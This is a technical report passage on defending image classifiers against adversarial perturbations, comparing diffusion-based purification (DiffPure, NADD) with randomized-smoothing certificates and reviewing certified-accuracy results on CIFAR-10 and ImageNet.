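The transition time depends on which classes have to stay distinct. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, prove this for images that form clusters, each with a single-peaked distribution. They assume a perfect score and unattacked starting images. If a class consists of several clusters, noising and then denoising its members returns members of the same class, as long as none of its noisy clusters overlaps noticeably with a noisy cluster from another class. With an intermediate amount of noise, a brown cat may change colour but still come back as a cat.

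In their result, the safe noising time grows with the logarithm of the smallest distance between a cluster in the class and one outside it. The logarithm appears because their process shrinks the image exponentially over time. The tolerable ratio of noise to image contrast is proportional to the distance itself.

Evidence from trained models is consistent with this. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) finds that whether a denoised image will show an animal or a vehicle is settled at roughly twice the noise level at which the particular kind of animal is settled. *Theory of Speciation Transitions in Diffusion Models with General Class Structure* (2026) describes a similar sequence, with a range of noise levels in which the denoised result alternates between cat and dog but never becomes a bird. A purifier operating in that range would be adequate for a classifier that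 separates mammals from birds but useless for one that separates cats from dogs.

Physicists use the term speciation for the emergence of a class as noise is removed, the reverse of its loss as noise is added. According to *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024), when this happens depends on the variance of the images along the direction in which they vary most. In the two-class example, the signal and the noise along that direction are equally strong at t = 0.09 when the classes differ in one direction, and at t = 0.34 when they differ in 25 (own arithmetic).

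*Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes two definitions of the speciation time. It can be the time when an ideal classifier can no longer identify the class of the noisy image, or the time when separate peaks appear in the noisy distribution. These times can differ, and only the first measures what a purifier can preserve.

The theory also assumes part of what premise 5 needs. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) requires that an ideal classifier can still identify a class with high probability after a small amount of noise. This ensures that the classes are distinct groups of images, but it excludes labels that depend on tiny details. The paper also proposes checking a given set of labels on a trained model by tracking how uncertain the class is given the noisy image. This uncertainty is the original uncertainty about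 the label minus the mutual information between the label and the noisy image, so a defender could use it to see how much label information remains at a planned t*.

### Accuracy at different purification times

In 2022, Nie and colleagues varied t* on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy with and without attacks. Without an attack, accuracy fell steadily as t* grew, for example from 91.0% at 0.075 to 89.0% at 0.1. Under each of three attacks, accuracy first rose and then fell. The best t* was 0.075, 0.1 or 0.15, depending on the attack. The highest value was for StAdv, which distorts the image spatially instead of changing its colour values. (The paper's text assigns 0.075 to the ℓ∞ attack and 0.1 to the ℓ2 attack. This is probably a slip, because its main experiments use the values the other way round and it describes the ℓ2 perturbations as the weakest.)

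The shape of these curves fits the trade-off between hiding the perturbation and keeping the class. The exact positions of the peaks are less certain, because later evaluations found the attack's gradients too weak. Pei and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with a projected gradient attack at 4/255.

| DiffPure's t* | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy as a share of accuracy without attack |
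|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% | 68% |

Robust accuracy peaks at 0.3, twice the t* that Nie and colleagues chose for ImageNet. The last column, calculated for this report, separates the two effects of the noise. From 0.3 to 0.4, the attack becomes slightly less effective relative to the purified classifier's accuracy without an attack. Robust accuracy still falls because purification alone now lowers accuracy by 11 points. This is consistent with a class transition that begins, for some images, well before half of the noising time has passed.

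These figures are not comparable with those from other evaluations. For the same classifier architecture, Nie and colleagues reported 67.8% accuracy without an attack at t* = 0.15, which is lower than the table's figures for larger amounts of noise.

Some labels remain recognizable under much more noise. Nie and colleagues also tested a classifier that detects eyeglasses on faces, with an attack budget of 16/255. At t* = 0.4, accuracy was 93.9% without an attack and robust accuracy was 89.5%. At t* = 0.5, the figures were 93.8% and 90.6%. Eyeglasses are a large, high-contrast feature in a predictable place, and the classifier only has to choose between two answers. A dog's breed would probably be unrecognizable at the same noise level.

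The high robust accuracy is weak evidence that the noise hid the perturbation, because Nie and colleagues measured it with BPDA, a weak attack that badly overestimated the robustness of other purifiers. For a 256×256 face image, a full perturbation of 16/255 is still 16 standard deviations of the noise at t = 0.5 (my calculation).

### NADD's attempt to add noise and keep the class

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 3.1 does not guarantee an output of the original class, a failure they call "purification error". Their purifier, NADD, is designed to avoid this error while using far more noise. Its best setting on CIFAR-10 adds noise with a standard deviation of 16 without shrinking the image, which corresponds to t* = 0.74 on DiffPure's schedule. A full-budget ℓ∞ perturbation then amounts to only 0.22 standard deviations of the noise, and the divergence between the noised versions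 of a single image and its attacked copy is 0.024 nats, compared with 52 at t* = 0.1 (own arithmetic). At this noise level, premise 2 nearly holds for every attack within the budget.

So much noise would also remove most of the class, so NADD steers the reverse process back towards the input. Each corrected step is a weighted average,

next image = (1 − w)·(ordinary denoising step) + w·(input + u),

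where u is a random vector whose length lies between a lower and an upper limit. The weight w shrinks as the noise decreases. The lower limit on u is meant to keep the output from landing exactly on the attacked input, and the upper limit keeps it close enough to preserve the class. Nguyen and colleagues call this region a ring.

The correction works as intended on clean images, since accuracy without an attack hardly depends on the amount of forward noise. But it restores the class by using the input image, so when that image has been attacked, it also reintroduces the perturbation. Because the output no longer depends on the noisy image alone, the small divergence after the forward process doesn't guarantee anything about the purified image.

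In Nguyen and colleagues' own tests, robust accuracy is close to zero if the correction continues to the end of the reverse process, which they attribute to the model reconstructing the perturbation. They therefore stop the correction at a noise level of about 0.4 to 0.6 and run the denoiser without it from there. For the ℓ∞ attack they stop at 0.585, which corresponds to t = 0.17 on DiffPure's schedule (own arithmetic), so the unguided part of the process covers roughly the same range of noise as DiffPure. Stopping earlier, at a higher noise level, lowers accuracy on clean images, so choosing when to stop involves the same trade-off as before.

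The ring probably does little to remove the perturbation. The best upper limits for the length of u lie between 0.4 and 1.0, while a full-budget perturbation has a length of 1.74 or 3.48, depending on the pixel scale. A random vector across 3,072 colour values is also nearly perpendicular to the perturbation, so it cancels almost none of it (own arithmetic). The paper's theorem that the output stays near the input has a similar limitation, because under attack the input is the attacked image.

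NADD nevertheless improves on earlier purifiers in the published tests. With the smaller WideResNet on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under a projected gradient attack was 59.5%, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure and 55.8% for Lee and Kim's purifier, which repeats the process eight times. Accuracy without an attack was about 90% for all three. On ImageNet, NADD scored 44.2% under AutoAttack, two percentage points more than Lee and Kim's purifier, and took about one second per image, while theirs took 47. These are general attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues leave it to future work to test perturbations tailored to the correction step.

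## A guarantee that includes the classifier and the worst case

NADD's published accuracies, like DiffPure's in 2022, hold only against the attacks someone has tried. Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of Gaussian noise to prove that no perturbation below a certain length can change the defence's answer. The defender classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee in its usual form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They suggest that the large random noise can "drown out" a small adversarial perturbation, which is also the intuition behind purification. But their theorem accounts for the classifier and for an attacker who picks the worst perturbation, both of which Theorem 3.1 leaves out.

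### How far a perturbation can shift a vote

Let x be an image and f any classifier. Suppose f labels a share p_A of the noisy copies x + ε as A, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. An attack moves the image to x + δ, so the noisy copies of the attacked image form a second Gaussian of the same width, centred a distance ‖δ‖ from the first. The proof determines how small the share labelled A can become among these copies.

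The noisy images that f labels A form a set with probability p_A under the first Gaussian. The worst set for the defender has that same probability under the first Gaussian and as little as possible under the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, the worst set consists of the points where the first density is largest relative to the second. For a noisy image z, the logarithm of that ratio is

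(‖δ‖² − 2δ·(z − x)) / (2σ²).

This depends on z only through its position along δ. The worst set is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For the set to have probability p_A, the boundary must lie at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian probability function Φ. The attack moves the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share of A is still at least

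Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

A keeps its majority if this is more than one half, which is true whenever

‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. (If the runner-up has a known share p_B, the radius is ½σ·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which can certify an answer that wins with less than half of the votes.)

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight. For any longer perturbation, some classifier has the same vote shares on x but gives a different majority answer once x is perturbed. A better guarantee would need more information about f than its votes.

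This theorem concerns a single image, whereas the contraction theorem compares two populations. It holds for every perturbation inside the radius, even if the attacker chooses δ last. It also starts from the classifier's own votes, and its proof doesn't need noisy attacked images to resemble noisy clean ones or denoised images to look clean, so premises 2 and 3 aren't needed. The theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images that the vote classifies correctly with at least a given radius.

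### The certificate at DiffPure's noise level

DiffPure's forward process produces √α·(x + σε) with σ² = (1−α)/α, which is the theorem's noisy copy multiplied by the known constant √α. At t* = 0.1, σ is 0.34 for pixel values from −1 to 1, or 0.17 for values from 0 to 1. Lengths below use the 0-to-1 scale unless stated otherwise. The theorem allows f to be random, so f can be the whole reverse process followed by a classifier. A majority vote over DiffPure runs is therefore a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.17.

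If 99% of the runs on an image give the same answer, the certified radius is 0.17 × 2.33, or about 0.40. At that distance, the noisy copies of the clean and attacked images are 2.33 standard deviations apart, and the total variation between them is 0.755. A bound based on total variation alone would allow the winning share to fall from 99% to about 24% there, and would guarantee a majority only up to a distance of 0.22. Using the actual vote share nearly doubles that radius with the same noise (own arithmetic).

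But a perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than four times the radius of 0.40. That radius covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 1.8/255. Certifying the full budget at this noise level would require an error rate of at most about one in 10²⁴ runs. DiffPure's ℓ2 setting is less demanding, but a budget of 0.5 at t* = 0.075 still requires fewer than one error in about 21,000 runs (own arithmetic).

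The defender also has to estimate p_A from a finite number of runs. Cohen and colleagues use 100 runs to guess the winning class and usually 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on p_A. They accept a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. Even if all n runs agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/n), so the number of runs limits the radius they can certify (my calculation from their formula).

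| Runs, all with the same answer | Largest certified radius | The same at t* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 0.74 |

A radius of 1.74 would require about 7 × 10²⁴ unanimous runs. Raising the noise to σ = 0.75, which corresponds to t = 0.34 on DiffPure's schedule, would also give this radius, but only if 99% of the runs still agreed at that level (own arithmetic).

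### A diffusion model inside the vote

An ordinary classifier does poorly on noisy images, so its p_A is low and it certifies little. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020 to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. They find the diffusion time at which (1−α)/α equals σ², multiply the noisy image by √α, and run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image. A standard classifier then labels the estimate, and they repeat this for every vote. A bad denoiser lowers p_A and therefore the certified radius, but the guarantee is still valid.

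Running the network once takes less compute than the full reverse process and also gave higher accuracy. The full process adds fresh noise at each step and, as expected from a sampler that draws from the posterior, produces sharp details that may belong to another class. The number of steps does not seem to be the problem, since a deterministic sampler that runs the network 35 times per image reached 73.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images noised at σ = 0.5, compared with 64.0% for a single step, using a Wide-ResNet classifier.

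Carlini and colleagues also asked why a diffusion model works better than a denoiser trained specifically for the task. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of images denoised by a network they trained only on that level, compared with 72.3% for a network trained on the full range of noise levels, as diffusion models are.

Their ImageNet results show what a larger radius costs. The classifier scores 88.6% on ordinary images, and each certificate uses 10,000 votes.

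| σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 3.2σ. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 allows larger radii but lowers accuracy without an attack by almost 23 points, because the noise removes class information. Even the radius in the last column is far below the usual ImageNet budget, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255, which can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1 on a 224×224 image (own arithmetic).

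### DensePure's vote within the vote

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) returns to a random reverse process with several steps. It runs this process 40 times on each noisy copy, classifies the 40 results, and uses the majority answer as that copy's single vote in the outer procedure. The same certificate applies because the theorem allows f to be random.

The inner vote is meant to correct the sampler's random mistakes, since a majority of 40 runs usually gives the class that the noisy image most probably shows. Consistent with this, more denoising steps raised certified accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests when the inner vote was used and lowered it when the vote was left out. However, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, going from one inner vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images, both for DensePure and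 for the paper's own method.

Xiao and colleagues also analyse an idealised purifier that returns the single most probable clean image for a given input. It gives the right label whenever the returned image has the same label as the original, even if it is a different image. Consider two images with different labels, a distance D apart, with densities p and p′ in the clean population. By their theorem, the purifier tolerates a shift from the first towards the second of up to

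D/2 + σ²·ln(p/p′)/D.

Suppose white pixels (+1) are ten times as common as black ones (−1). On this scale σ is 0.34 at t* = 0.1, and a black pixel tolerates a shift of up to 0.87 towards white. At σ = 1 this limit is negative, so the purifier turns a black pixel white even without an attack (own arithmetic). More noise gives more weight to how common an image is and less to what the input shows. Nobody knows p for photographs, so this theorem cannot certify a real image. DensePure's certified figures all come from the smoothing theorem.

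### Certified accuracies up to 2026

The next table gives certified accuracies in percent at several ℓ2 radii, each with the best noise level for that radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 43 | 22 | 49 | 37 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 63.0 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 13.1 |
| DensePure | 64.6 | 37.4 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 25.8 |
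| Robust to misjudged noise (2025) | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 29 |

When Xiao and colleagues ran the single-step method themselves, it certified 59.8% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, rather than 54.3%. This reduces DensePure's lead to about seven points.

The last row comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). A single denoising step misjudges part of the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it learned from. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that makes this error most harmful and train the classifier on the resulting images. They claim state-of-the-art results, and their CIFAR-10 figure at radius 1.0 is the highest in the table. On ImageNet, DensePure's 2022 figures are higher than theirs at radii 0.5 and 1.0. The ImageNet comparison is weak evidence, because they certified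 only 100 images, which gives a sampling error of four to five points (own arithmetic), and used a smaller classifier.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network to give matching internal representations to images at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to output labels directly. They report certified accuracies on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than Carlini and colleagues, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. So a defence can benefit from what diffusion models learn about noise without producing a denoised image.

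In the ImageNet table, no single σ is best at both small and large radii, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. However, the proof compares two Gaussians of equal width, so it does not apply if an attacker's change to the image also changes σ. A second smoothed model therefore picks σ and certifies that the choice stays the same for nearby images. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii. The second model adds about 60% to the computation, and the paper reports a relative improvement of 15.7% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 over earlier methods that adapt the noise.

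*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher numbers, including 82.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0. That radius is in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, so it covers far fewer perturbations than an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. The method also replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image to calculate how the noise affects the network's output. A guarantee for the real network would require a bound on the error of that approximation.

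### What the votes cost

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Carlini and colleagues need one run of a large diffusion network for each of their 10,000 votes. DensePure's main setting has 40 inner votes with ten steps each, or 400 network runs per outer vote and four million per certificate. Lei and colleagues report that certifying one ImageNet image with DensePure can take 52 minutes. Four million runs in that time would require almost 1,300 a second (own arithmetic), so they probably used a lighter setting.

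A defender who only wants an answer, without a radius, needs fewer votes. With 100 votes per ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues got each answer in 0.15 seconds. To keep the risk of returning the wrong winner at 0.1%, their procedure abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 votes each and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force the defence to abstain without leaving the certified radius, by moving an image to where two classes are nearly tied.

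Researchers are still studying the amount of computation that smoothing requires. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as the certification method that scales best to large models and datasets. It proposes a test that needs less computation and can replace the full vote on many images, with a controlled risk of wrongly approving an image.

### A single run does not inherit the guarantee

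DiffPure as published runs once and returns that answer. The certificate covers the majority answer over many runs, which can be right even if a single run is often wrong. For an image on which 99% of runs are correct, with σ = 0.17, the derivation gives these lower limits on the share of runs that stay correct under perturbation (own arithmetic).

| Length of the perturbation | Guaranteed share of correct runs |
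|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1.74 | practically 0% |

Just inside the certified radius, the vote is safe, but a single run could be wrong half the time. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times would then almost certainly get at least one wrong answer. At half the radius, the guaranteed chance that all ten runs are correct is about 27% (own arithmetic). The formula gives a useful limit on a single-run purifier's errors only for perturbations much smaller than the radius.

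### No certificate does not mean a successful attack

Smoothing cannot certify a full-budget ℓ∞ perturbation at t* = 0.1, but that doesn't mean such a perturbation defeats the defence. Cohen and colleagues describe their method as conservative, meaning it may fail to certify an image even when no harmful perturbation exists. The worst case in the proof is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, and a real purifier and classifier may have no such boundary near the image.

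The mismatch between the two norms adds to the gap. An ℓ2 radius of 1.74 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation within 8/255, but it also covers changes outside the ℓ∞ budget, such as moving three colour values across their whole range (own arithmetic). A defence could fail against those changes and still withstand every perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget.

However, the certificate does not depend on the perturbation's pattern. Even the low-frequency attacks that Kassis and colleagues used against DiffPure cannot change a certified vote if they are shorter than the radius.

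Certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, apart from the small statistical risk, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. For DiffPure at t* = 0.1, even a unanimous vote over 128 runs certifies a radius of at most 0.28 (own arithmetic), so certified accuracy at the full ℓ∞ budget is zero. With the same setup and budget, Kassis and colleagues measured 47.72% accuracy under attack.
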